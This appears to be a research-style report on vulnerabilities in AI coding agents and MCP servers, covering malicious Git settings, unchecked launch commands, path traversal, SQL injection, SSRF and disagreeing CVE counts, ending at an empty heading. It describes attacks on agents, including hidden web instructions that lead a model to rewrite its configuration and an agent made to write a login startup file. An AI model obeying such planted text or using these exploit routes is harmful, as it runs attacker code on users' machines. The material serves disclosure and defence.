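A program can also run an attacker's command even when every argument is correct. Coding agents often run `git status` in the background to find out which files have changed. The command is fixed and contains nothing from a model or a server. But Git reads settings from the project's folder, and some of those settings name a program for Git to run. Whoever prepared the folder can therefore choose a program that starts when the agent runs `git status`.

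The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security firm Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws of this kind in seven coding agents in September 2026. Four had no patch at the time. The attacker's program ran with the user's permissions, outside the sandbox meant to restrict the agent's commands, and the agent didn't ask for approval.

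One of the patched cases was in goose, an open-source agent, before version 1.44.0 (CVE-2026-72718). Its `goose review` command overrode only the Git setting that controls how file names appear, and left the others as the folder defined them. The attacker's program started before goose had contacted a model, so neither a model's ability to recognise an attack nor a prompt asking the user to approve tool calls could have stopped it. OpenAI had already fixed three flaws of the same type in Codex when it published CVEs for them on the day of Manifold's disclosure.

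The attack works only if the victim gets the project as a folder with Git's hidden `.git` directory already in it, for instance in an archive, on a USB stick or through a shared drive. Colleagues and consultants do exchange work this way. But an attacker can't just publish a project and wait for people to clone it, because `git clone`, the normal way to copy a project, doesn't copy the attacker's settings.

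For developers of agents, Manifold's advice in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* is to override the project's settings on every background call. For a setting that helps Git find changed files quickly, the safe form is:

```sh
git -c core.fsmonitor=false status
```

The `-c` option overrides the folder's value for a setting during this one run. This command overrides only one setting, so a developer who relies on this method has to know every setting that can start a program during the call, including any that future versions of Git add.

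Agents can also wait to run Git until the user has confirmed that they trust the folder. Anthropic did this in Claude Code 2.0.34, released in November 2025, but the security firm Sonar reported in April 2026 that a related problem remained. Manifold found that version 2.1.193, from June 2026, again ran Git before the user had confirmed trust, and confirmed that version 2.1.196 fixed this for the route it had found. Developers can easily change the order of an agent's startup steps by accident. A user who wants to work on a colleague's project will also probably confirm that they trust it, so agents need a safe form of the call in any case. Editors for human programmers have had the same type of flaw, including Visual Studio Code in 2021 and JetBrains' editors in 2022.

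### A setting that names the program to launch

MCP itself includes a way of starting programs. When a client uses a local server, it launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output. The protocol calls this the STDIO transport. A configuration file tells the client what to launch:

```json
{
  "command": "python3",
  "args": ["weather_server.py"]
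}
```

This format does not restrict `command` to MCP servers. If it contains `echo`, the client runs `echo` and only afterwards reports that the connection failed, because it received no valid MCP message.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* (April 2026) treats this as a design flaw in Anthropic's MCP software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code that other developers build on. The SDK launched whatever command and arguments an application passed to it, without checking them. OX found the same weakness in many products, and its advisory lists CVEs for twelve of them.

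LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies send requests to different AI models, is a typical example (CVE-2026-30623). Users with an account could add an MCP server by submitting a configuration like the one above. LiteLLM then ran the command in it, so any account holder could run any program on the company's machine. Versions 1.83.6-nightly and 1.83.7-stable fixed the flaw. Requiring an account limited the danger here, but it offers little protection on a platform such as Bisheng, where OX found the same flaw and anyone can register.

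Flowise, a program for building agents, had tried to prevent such attacks by accepting only certain commands, among them `npm` and `npx`, which install and run JavaScript packages. But `npx` has an option, `-c`, that runs a command in a shell, so an attacker could put a forbidden command in the arguments of a permitted program (CVE-2026-40933). OX lists Flowise versions above 3.1.0 as affected and names no fixed release. OX used the same method against Upsonic, whose developers responded by adding a warning for users.

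A list of permitted program names is therefore a weak defence if the user also chooses the arguments. It would remain weak if the developer blocked `-c`, because the normal purpose of `npx` is to download a package and run its code, and an attacker can publish a package. An application that serves several users is safer if its administrator defines each complete launch command and users only select one by name:

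```python
SERVERS = {
    "weather": ["python3", "/opt/tools/weather_server.py"],
    "calendar": ["python3", "/opt/tools/calendar_server.py"],
}

command = SERVERS[choice]
```

An application that limits which types of MCP server users can add has to enforce that limit in its backend. DocsGPT's web page offered only remote MCP servers, but the backend still accepted STDIO configurations (CVE-2026-26015). An attacker could fill in the form, intercept the request and change the server type to STDIO before sending the request on.

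Anthropic regards the behaviour as intended. OX lists the Model Context Protocol and Claude Code, along with projects from LangChain, Amazon and NVIDIA, among those whose maintainers dismissed its findings as expected behaviour. The maintainers gave three reasons, which OX does not match to particular vendors. Some said their system is designed to let the user run code. Others said their software only provides the connection, and that developers who build on it are responsible for using it safely. A third group said a sandbox contains the damage. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the free computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

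Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes a more detailed reply in a related dispute over Claude Code. A project's own files could specify which servers to launch, and a malicious pull request could change those files. According to the reply, the user had already trusted the project, and Claude Code launches local servers on the basis of that trust. The reply also placed later malicious changes to a trusted project outside the trust prompt's threat model.

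If OX is right, Anthropic should change the SDK, and products that depend on it would receive the protection with their next update. He et al. argue more generally that one fix to a shared SDK reaches many projects, while leaving the work to each application lets the same flaw recur. If Anthropic is right, the SDK needs no repair, and LiteLLM, Flowise and every other application that accepts launch commands must decide who may supply them.

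Anthropic has the stronger argument, which is that the decisive check belongs in the application. A function that launches a local server must be able to start a program, and it can't determine who wrote the configuration. As with `lookup_host`, the danger depends on whose machine runs the command. In LiteLLM, one person supplies the configuration and another person's machine runs the command, and only the application can detect that.

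Even on a personal computer, someone other than the user may have written the setting. OX found that a malicious web page could add a server to a local copy of GPT Researcher, an agent that compiles reports (CVE-2025-65720). In the code editor Windsurf, hidden instructions in web content could lead the model to change the configuration, and the editor would then launch the attacker's program without any action by the user (CVE-2026-30615). OX found a similar route in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but in these tools the user must approve the change to the file. Because of that approval, their developers don't consider it a vulnerability, even if the user doesn't understand what the change will do.

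OX's findings also show that many developers didn't realise that a form for adding an MCP server lets people run programs. Anthropic could make this harder to overlook, for example by having the SDK refuse to launch anything until the application specifies which commands it permits. The Flowise case suggests that this requirement wouldn't stop every attack, but it would force developers to decide which commands to allow, which many of them apparently never did.

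### Text that becomes program code

An attacker's text can also become code without a shell or a separate program. Python's `eval` and `exec` functions run a string as Python code, so a calculator tool that passes the model's formula to `eval` will compute `2 + 2` but will also run any other expression, such as `print("hello")`. A developer can avoid this by using a parser that understands only numbers and arithmetic. If the tool is supposed to run whole programs that the model has written, the developer has to restrict what those programs can reach. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, had a critical flaw in the broader class of code injection, which an attacker could exploit without an account. The same problem can arise earlier, when a tool generates code. Orval writes MCP servers from a machine-readable description of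 a web service, and it copied the description's summary text into the new program between quotation marks (CVE-2026-22785). A quotation mark in the summary could end the string, and whatever followed became part of the program. Orval's developers fixed this in version 7.18.0 by sanitizing the summary. A second flaw soon appeared in another field that Orval copied in the same way (CVE-2026-23947), and He and colleagues recommend version 8.0.2 or later to cover both.

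## What goes wrong in tools that open files, query databases or fetch addresses?

Many tools pass the model's values to a file system, a database or a network instead of starting a program. A database can interpret part of a value as an instruction, just as a shell can. Tools that open files or fetch addresses fail in a slightly different way, because they accept the text of a path or address as proof that the caller is allowed to access whatever it leads to.

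### A path that leads out of its folder

Suppose a tool reads notes for an agent and should open only files in the folder `/data`. A developer might write:

```python
def read_note(path: str) -> str:
    if not path.startswith("/data"):
        raise ValueError("outside the allowed folder")
    with open(path) as file:
        return file.read()
```

The check looks at the text of the path, but the operating system opens whatever file the path leads to. All of these paths pass the check:

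| Path from the model | What the check misses | File that opens |
|---|---|---|
| `/data/../etc/hostname` | `..` means the folder above | `/etc/hostname` |
| `/data/latest` | `latest` is a symbolic link | wherever the link points |
| `/data-old/notes.txt` | another folder's name starts with the same letters | `/data-old/notes.txt` |

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that redirects any program opening it to another path. A link to `/etc/hostname` would expose only the computer's name, but an attacker could use the same method to reach private keys or passwords.

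Fixing one of these problems leaves the others. If the developer adds a slash, so that a path has to start with `/data/`, the check rejects `/data-old/notes.txt` but still accepts the first two. The tool should work out where the path leads before comparing it with the allowed folder:

```python
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path("/data").resolve()

def read_note(name: str) -> str:
    path = (ROOT / name).resolve()
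    if not path.is_relative_to(ROOT):
        raise ValueError("outside the allowed folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

Here `resolve` removes the `..` parts and follows links, and `is_relative_to` compares whole folder names, so `/data-old` no longer counts as part of `/data`. He and colleagues also conclude from their path traversal case that a check has to use the same form of the path as the operation that follows it. A small gap remains, because someone who can change the folder's contents could add a link after the check but before the read.

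Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes two such flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem server, which lets an agent read and write files in folders the user chooses. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both. The first was the prefix mistake (CVE-2025-53110). When the user allowed only `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, the server would also open a neighbouring folder named `allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`.

The second flaw involved symbolic links (CVE-2025-53109), and it got past a check that the developers had written for exactly this purpose. Simplified, the code was:

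```js
try {
  const real = await fs.realpath(requested);
  if (!isAllowed(real)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return real;
} catch {
  // For new files that don't exist yet
  const parent = await fs.realpath(path.dirname(requested));
  if (!isAllowed(parent)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return requested;
}
```

The `try` block follows the link, finds that it leads outside the allowed folders and raises an error. But a JavaScript `catch` block handles every error from its `try` block, including this one. The `catch` block therefore treats the link as a new file, checks only the folder that contains the link, and approves the request.

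An attacker still has to get a symbolic link into a folder that the server accepts. In Beber's demonstration, a less privileged user of the same computer created the link. A link could also arrive with a project from the internet, because Git copies symbolic links along with other files. During the tests, Claude commented that it had accessed a folder that was not on the allowed list and that this might be a security vulnerability, but only after the server had carried out the request.

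### The folder limits in mcp-server-git

Besides the argument injection described earlier, Anthropic's mcp-server-git had two flaws in its folder restrictions. The option `--repository` is meant to restrict the server to one repository, a project folder that Git tracks. Every tool call names a repository in the argument `repo_path`. According to MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), the server never checked that `repo_path` was inside the repository set by `--repository` (CVE-2025-68145). A caller could use the tools on any other repository the server could access, for example to read the changes in a different client's project.

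He and colleagues describe the check as incomplete and give an example path that starts with `../`. The line of code that Kennedy reproduces fits the official record better:

```python
repo_path = Path(arguments["repo_path"])
```

This only converts the model's text into a path, so a caller could supply the full path of another repository without using `..`. The fix resolves both paths, including any links, and then checks that one contains the other.

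The `git_init` tool could create a repository in any folder the server could access (CVE-2025-68143). This does little damage by itself, since Git only adds a hidden folder for its records. But the server's other tools worked only on existing repositories, and `git_init` made any folder eligible for them, according to MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025). A caller could turn a folder of private documents into a repository and then use the other tools on it. The developers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 because they intended the server only for existing repositories.

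He and colleagues rate both flaws as critical, but the official records give them medium scores of 6.4 and 6.5.

The December 2025 repair of `repo_path` didn't cover the file names inside a repository. The `git_add` tool, which selects files for the next saved version, accepted names containing `../` until release 2026.1.14. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) explains that the library function it used didn't stop such names from pointing outside the repository. A private file from elsewhere on the computer could end up in a saved version, and the agent could then upload it with the project.

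### Queries built by joining strings

Most database tools send instructions in SQL, a language for reading and changing tables. A tool that finds notes by author could build its query like this:

```python
cursor.execute(
    "SELECT title FROM notes WHERE author = '" + author + "'"
)
```

With the author `Ada`, this returns the titles of Ada's notes. If the model supplies `Ada' OR 'a' = 'a`, the database receives:

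```sql
SELECT title FROM notes WHERE author = 'Ada' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The quotation mark in the value ended the name early, and the rest became a second condition. That condition is true for every row, so the query returns everyone's titles. This is SQL injection, and the usual fix is to pass the value separately, as a parameter:

```python
cursor.execute(
    "SELECT title FROM notes WHERE author = ?", (author,)
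)
```

The database now receives the query with a placeholder and fills in the value itself. It searches for an author whose name is the whole strange string and finds none. This change is similar to replacing a shell command with a list of arguments.

A parameter can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or a database. The server mysql-mcp-server needed a table name (CVE-2026-11529), and VulDB's *designcomputer mysql_mcp_server 0.2.2 SQL Injection* contains the line that inserted it:

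```python
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {table} LIMIT 100")
```

The table name came from an address of the form `mysql://notes/data`, through which an MCP client can read a table without calling a tool. A question mark in place of `{table}` would only cause an error, so the developer has to check the name against the list of existing tables. GitLab's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026) lists 0.3.0 as the fixed version.

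The same mistake occurred in a tool of the server for Apache Doris, a database system for analysing large amounts of data (CVE-2025-66335). The network company Akamai found that the server checked users' logins, assigned each a clearance level and validated queries before running them. But the function that ran a query also took a database name, which the server put in front of the query unchecked. An attacker could enter whole SQL statements in place of the name. The validator looked only at the first part of a query, which made the problem worse. Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025.

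### Tools that accept whole queries

Developers can't always write the query in advance. If a manager wants to ask an agent anything about last year's sales, the model has to write the SQL, and the tool has to accept a complete query. Parameters don't help here because the model supplies the whole query rather than a value within it. As with tools that run any shell command, the tool is vulnerable if a caller can exceed the limit the developer set, which for databases is usually read-only access.

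Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, tried to enforce this limit with a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and in a read-only one PostgreSQL refuses any change. The server opened the transaction, ran the model's query, and then closed the transaction with `ROLLBACK`. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows how a caller could escape. The library accepted several statements at once, so the query could close the transaction itself. With a harmless second statement, PostgreSQL would receive:

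```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;
COMMIT; CREATE TABLE hello (n integer);
ROLLBACK;
```

The middle line comes from the model. `COMMIT` ends the read-only transaction, so PostgreSQL creates the table and the final `ROLLBACK` cannot undo it.

Other servers have checked the wording of the query. The `read_query` tool of mcp-database-server accepted any query that began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading (CVE-2025-59333). But a `SELECT` can call a function stored in the database that changes data, according to the advisory from CIRCL. This check has the same weakness as `startswith("/data")`, because the start of a query doesn't determine what it does.

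Akamai found a similar check in the server for Apache Pinot, another database system, and the flaw (CVE-2026-49257) received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The missing login was the more serious problem, because anyone who could reach the server over the network could query any table. The developers later added a login, which lowers the severity when an administrator turns it on, but they did not change the check.

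The database's own permissions are a better place for the limit. An administrator can create a separate account for the agent and grant it only what it needs:

```sql
CREATE ROLE notes_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON notes TO notes_reader;
```

If the tool logs in as `notes_reader`, PostgreSQL rejects any query that would change the notes or read the company's other tables, however the model words it, so the tool no longer has to recognise dangerous queries. The account must also match the person the agent is working for, because if all of a company's customers share one account, the database can't determine whose rows a query should return.

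Datadog recommends restricted accounts but found an attack that such accounts don't stop. The PostgreSQL server reused its connections for several callers, so a setting changed by one caller stayed for the next. An attacker could leave the transaction and set a time limit of one millisecond. Most other users' queries on that connection would then fail until the server replaced the connection. Datadog's patch makes PostgreSQL accept only one statement per call and closes the connection afterwards.

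The patch was available from April 2025 in another company's copy of the server. Anthropic corrected its own source code in May and retired the server, but didn't publish a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

A read-only mode can also fail because the server doesn't apply it to the accounts it should restrict. Apache's *Improper Access Control results in bypassing a "read-only" mode for doris-mcp-server* describes a flaw that let someone with a read-only account make changes (CVE-2025-58337). Version 0.6.0 fixed this flaw, but according to Akamai, version 0.6 still had the unchecked database name.

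### An address that leads inside the network

A tool that fetches a web page sends the request from the machine it runs on. That machine can often reach places the attacker can't, such as a company's internal websites or a program on the same computer that answers only local requests. In a server-side request forgery (SSRF) attack, the attacker makes the tool fetch one of these and may get the contents back through the model.

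Markdownify, as mentioned earlier, originally checked only that the address wasn't empty (CVE-2025-5276). The flaw affected three of its tools, according to GCVE (2025): the web page converter and two others for Bing searches and YouTube pages. The patch that Shi and colleagues reproduce added two checks, which in simplified form are:

```js
const parsed = new URL(url);
if (!["http:", "https:"].includes(parsed.protocol))
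  throw new Error("Only http: and https: are allowed");
if (is_ip_private(parsed.hostname))
  throw new Error("Private address");
```

The first rejects `file:` addresses, which would open files on the server's own machine. The second rejects numerical addresses reserved for private networks, such as `192.168.0.1`, and those that point back to that machine, such as `127.0.0.1`.

A commenter on the patch objected that the second check was minimal and had all the known bypasses of the project it was based on. Shi and colleagues therefore call the change a mitigation rather than a fix. A second CVE, CVE-2025-65512, confirmed the objection in December 2025. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package* (2025) describes two ways to bypass the patch.

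One way to get past a check for private addresses is to use a host name. Anyone who owns a domain can make a name under it, such as `notes.example.com`, point to `127.0.0.1`. A check that examines only the text of the name lets it through, because it doesn't look like a private address. The other way is to use a redirect, a reply that sends a program on to a different address. The attacker supplies an ordinary public address that redirects to a private one. Markdownify checked the first address, but its `fetch` function then followed the redirect without checking the second.

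As with file paths, the tool has to check the destination, not the text. It should look up the host name, check every IP address returned, and connect to one of those it checked. If it looks the name up again when it connects, an attacker can change the answer in between, as in DNS rebinding. The tool has to repeat all these steps after a redirect. Even a developer who knows the problem can easily get this wrong. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) records a critical SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server, another server by Markdownify's developer, in the functions that validate the URL and the IP address it resolves to. The flaw affects versions from 1.1.0 up to, but not including, 1.2.0.

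A tool that needs only a few websites can avoid most of this work by rejecting all others. Markdownify can't, because its users expect it to convert any web page.

### The same flaw at Google, JPMorgan and elsewhere

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed an SSRF flaw in an MCP server. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five flaws.

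In Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an attacker needed to control only the path, the part of an address after the host name. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) explains that a suitable path could make the intended site reply with a redirect, which the Toolbox followed to any address, including internal ones. Google's fix guards against DNS rebinding and lets administrators list allowed and blocked address ranges.

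JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched pages. One accepted only addresses on a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan's developers introduced this flaw when they extended code from an Amazon project, which never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. Weaviate's fix restricted certain settings to Google's own hosts.

Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. The five cases support this, and JPMorgan's is especially strong evidence because the flaw wasn't in the code JPMorgan had copied. The cases don't establish how common the flaw is, because they come from one person who was looking for it. Many of the details also come from Mohiuddin's own account, although Google published its flaw independently in July. Mohiuddin says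 five of the US federal government's MCP servers still have open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

### From a file or a query to running code

An attacker who can write files can often run programs too, because operating systems start programs listed in certain files. On macOS, a file in the `LaunchAgents` folder can specify a program to start at login. Beber used the symbolic-link flaw in the Filesystem server to have Claude write such a file, and Calculator opened at the next login. Attackers can similarly use files that schedule regular tasks, or Git settings that specify a program.

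Two tools together can let an attacker do what neither allows alone. Kennedy points to an attack by the security firm Cyata that needed both mcp-server-git and the Filesystem server, and advises companies to assess the combinations of servers they run. An attacker who can only read files may still find a password or key and use it to log in and run commands.

SQL queries can also access more than a database's own tables. An advisory in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes an example in Vanna, a program that queries databases for its users. When Vanna ran with the database system DuckDB, an attacker's SQL could use built-in file-reading functions to fetch internal web addresses, which is an SSRF attack. Some database systems also let an account with administrator rights write files or start programs. If a tool logs in with such an account, SQL injection can have the same result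 as command injection.

Fetching an address can have this effect when an internal program accepts commands without a login. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* warns that one mishandled address in an MCP server can let an attacker run code on a developer's laptop or gain a foothold in a company's cloud account. Such chains make vulnerabilities hard to count by type, because one analyst may record the unchecked path or address, and another the code that the attacker ran.

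## Do these flaws make up most CVEs in agent software?

The claim has three versions: that command injection alone accounts for most CVEs in agent software, that taint-style flaws together do, and, more modestly, that tool code has more recorded flaws than model-facing text does. Several researchers have counted disclosed flaws, and they put the share from command injection anywhere from about 7% to 60%.

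### Two counts of flaws in MCP software

Shi and colleagues counted 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers, and 27 of them (50.9%) were command injections. Nine path traversals, three SSRF flaws, two code injections and two SQL injections bring the total of taint-style flaws to 43 (81.1%). The other ten involve unauthorized access or DNS rebinding.

Command injection has the narrowest possible majority, so its share would fall below half if a reviewer moved one of the 27 flaws to another type. This could easily happen because the classification has no separate type for argument injection.

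He et al. began with almost the same search as Shi et al. but got a very different result. They looked for CVEs from January 2025 to February 2026 that mention "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records, while Shi et al. had found 116 in the National Vulnerability Database. Most of the results had nothing to do with agents, because MCP is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, Linux drivers and industrial control. After removing duplicates and invalid entries, He et al. dropped 72 records that didn't mention MCP in connection with AI, eight that mentioned it only in passing, and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed.

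Seven of the 24 remaining CVEs (29%) are command injections. With five path traversals and four cases of remote code execution, they make up 16 of the 24 (66.7%). These figures include MCP clients and SDKs as well as servers. Only two of the seven command injections are in servers. Eight of the 11 server flaws belong to the three leading types, but five of those eight are path traversals. For servers, one team classified half of the flaws as command injection, while the other classified two of 11 that way.

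Gaps in the list from He et al. probably explain part of this difference. He et al. write that their filter kept every known high-severity case from public advisories, but the list lacks a critical flaw in Anthropic's MCP Inspector that their own paper discusses. It also lacks the mcp-remote flaw, although they cite JFrog's report on it, and the command injections in Framelink, ios-simulator-mcp and aws-mcp-server. The list is sorted as text, in descending order of identifier, and ends at CVE-2025-66414. All five missing flaws would come after that point, so some of the search results may have been lost. He et al. had two reviewers check 30 excluded records, but this check could not find records that never reached the filter.

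Adding the four missing command injections would raise their share of the list to 11 of 28, or 39%. But that correction would be one-sided, because the list also lacks flaws of other types, such as those in Markdownify and the Filesystem server.

Inconsistent labels are another problem. He et al. label one of Orval's two nearly identical flaws command injection and the other remote code execution, which describes what an attacker achieves rather than the mistake in the code. They attribute flaws in Flowise and in the chat application LibreChat to poor control over who may run commands, but classify the Flowise flaw as unauthorized access and the LibreChat flaw as command injection. They also count the argument injection in mcp-server-git as command injection. With so few records, two or three such decisions noticeably change the result.

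The highest figure comes second-hand from *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a blog post from a company that sells MCP security software. According to the post, Arve Kjoelen, a former head of security at McAfee, examined 99 MCP-related CVEs published in 2025 and traced roughly 60% of them to command injection, mainly CWE-77 and CWE-78. The post does not list the CVEs or explain how Kjoelen classified them, so the figure is hard to weigh against the others. If the total of 99 is right, both academic teams worked with a small part of the MCP flaws on record.

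### Hundreds of advisories for one agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can use a computer's shell, files and browser and takes instructions through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. It became popular within weeks in January 2026 and attracted many security researchers. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 security advisories filed for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the agent each one affects.

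| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which checks and routes all connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy, which decides what the shell may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch, which carries out the model's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container that isolates tools | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context window | 11 | 2.3% |
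| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

Tool dispatch and the command policy, which are closest to the flaws described so far, together account for 31%. The gateway and the messaging channels account for 51%. OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, each with its own code for checking whether a sender is on the allowlist, and many of the channel flaws arose because some of this code relied on details that senders can change about themselves.

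The command policy failed because it relied on matching a command's text to identify it. Suwansathit and colleagues trace a family of bypasses to this approach. For example, GNU programs accept shortened option names, so `sort --outp=list.txt` does the same as `sort --output=list.txt`, but a check that looks only for the full name misses the short one.

The shares also changed quickly. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, 45% concerned tool dispatch or the command policy, and 39% concerned the gateway or channels. Of the 280 advisories added by April, 60 (21%) concerned tool dispatch or the command policy. The researchers who joined later may have looked at different parts of the program, so the percentages partly reflect where people searched.

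Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collected 602 OpenClaw advisories up to 15 May and kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable JavaScript or TypeScript code. OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had labelled the flaws by type. Only 30 of the 446 (6.7%) are operating-system command injections. Another 31 are path traversals and 20 are SSRF flaws. The largest type, with 77 advisories, is incorrect authorization (CWE-863), where a program checks permissions but lets through someone it shouldn't.

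The 6.7% figure probably understates how often an attacker could run a forbidden command. By mid-April, 77 advisories concerned the command policy, more than twice the number of command injections Zhang and colleagues counted a month later. They left out about a quarter of the advisories, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Many policy bypasses must carry other labels, such as incorrect authorization or an incomplete list of forbidden inputs (CWE-184). Even if every command policy advisory counted as command injection, the share in April would have been 16%.

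### Other software built on language models

Agent software includes more than MCP servers and OpenClaw. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories. These cover agent frameworks but also programs that only run models, such as vLLM and Ollama. A quarter of the 133 affected packages had little or nothing to do with language models, but they accounted for only 35 of the advisories.

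Code injection was the most common type, with 24 advisories. CWE-77 appeared on 22 and CWE-78 on 19, so command injection accounts for at most 41 of the 295 advisories, or 14%. The total may be lower because one advisory can list both. Unsafe deserialization, in which a program turns stored data back into objects and may run code hidden in the data, appeared on 22. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models.

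### Why the counts disagree

The table below compares the counts. Its taint-style column covers the five types that Shi et al. recorded: command injection, code injection, SQL injection, path traversal and SSRF. The last row is a baseline for all open-source software, from GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. "At most" means that some records may carry several labels, or that a type was too rare to appear in the published list.

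| Count | Sample and end date | Command injection | Five taint-style types | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 53 flaws in MCP servers, February 2026 | 51% | 81% | 75% take effect when a tool is called |
| He and colleagues | 24 CVEs in MCP servers, clients and SDKs, February 2026 | 29% | 67%, counting remote code execution | 46% are in servers |
| Kjoelen, second-hand | 99 MCP-related CVEs, 2025 | about 60% | not reported | none |
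| Shifat and colleagues | 295 advisories mentioning language models, January 2026 | at most 14% | at most 36% | 18 of 100 examined closely involve prompt injection |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | 470 OpenClaw advisories, April 2026 | not counted | not counted | 31% tool dispatch and command policy, 51% gateway and channels, 2% context window |
| Zhang and colleagues | 446 OpenClaw advisories, May 2026 | 7% | 18% to 21% | 17% incorrect authorization |
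| GitHub | 4,101 advisories for all kinds of software, 2025 | at most 5% | at most 18% | 16% cross-site scripting |

The share of CVEs that come from these flaws depends mostly on the kind of software. Many MCP servers are thin layers over a single program or service. A local server with one user has no accounts to manage or senders to verify, so the main place a developer can make a serious mistake is in the code that passes on the arguments. OpenClaw has to check who may give it commands on 15 platforms and which of its own components may communicate with each other. It has far more code for permissions, and researchers found many flaws there.

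A single large project can also outweigh dozens of small ones. The 45 servers in the sample from Shi et al. have 53 recorded flaws in total, while OpenClaw has 446 advisories. If the two sets were combined, command injection would make up 57 of 499, or 11%. That figure doesn't describe a typical MCP server, but it would be more relevant to a security team that has to process every new advisory.

Advisories and CVEs also cover different flaws. Some advisories have no CVE, and GitHub's reviewed advisories cover only packages from the software registries it supports, so some CVEs have no reviewed advisory. Of the 2,903 CVEs that GitHub itself published in 2025, 1,480 were for software outside those registries. An agent that people download from its maker's website could therefore have a CVE but be missing from a count of reviewed advisories.

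A keyword search for "MCP" also misses flaws in agents that call their tools some other way, and it may miss flaws in an MCP server if the CVE record describes what the server does without mentioning MCP. Broader search terms return unrelated packages, which researchers then have to remove by hand.

Shi et al. published in July 2026 and He et al. in November, but both stopped collecting MCP data in February, so they miss the launch-command flaws that OX Security made public in April and the Git-settings flaws from September. Both kinds of flaw let an attacker start a program, so including them could raise the share of command injection, depending on how the numbering authorities labelled them. Zhang et al.'s OpenClaw data run to mid-May.

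### How does other software compare?

GitHub reviewed 4,101 advisories for open-source software in 2025. The most common flaw, with 672 advisories (16%), was cross-site scripting, which lets outside text run as a script in a visitor's browser. Path traversal was second with 214. Neither CWE-77 nor CWE-78 was among the ten most common types. The tenth had 103 advisories, so the two together accounted for at most 206, or 5%.

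A ranking based on CVEs has similar top entries. The 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses from MITRE, which maintains the CWE system, draws on 39,080 CVEs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that cross-site scripting came first and SQL injection second.

The MCP servers studied by Shi et al. are therefore unusual. Command injection was at least ten times as common among their recorded flaws as in GitHub's advisories. The five taint-style types together made up 81% of the servers' recorded flaws, but at most 18% of the advisories.

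Part of this contrast comes from what the software does. Cross-site scripting is also a taint-style flaw, with a web page as the sink. MCP servers return most of their output to a model and rarely build pages for people, so they have fewer places where this flaw can occur. If cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization count as taint-style, the upper limit for software in general rises from 18% to 38%. Developers everywhere pass on untrusted data without checking it, but in MCP servers the data often goes to a shell, where the consequences are worse.

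OpenClaw looks much more ordinary in this respect. For a study of security fixes made with the help of coding agents, *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compiled a comparison group of 13,199 other advisories, weighted heavily towards 2026. Path traversal appeared on 7.0% of OpenClaw's advisories and 7.4% of the comparison group, and SSRF on 4.5% and 5.4%. Incorrect authorization, however, appeared on 17% of OpenClaw's advisories and only 6.0% of the comparison group.

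The baseline has also changed. Cross-site scripting fell from 16% of GitHub's 2025 advisories to 7.6% of the comparison group. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 advisories published in 2026 by 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. OpenClaw alone contributed 629, more than any other project in the database. A baseline of "software in general" now includes a good deal of agent software.

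### Which versions of the claim hold?

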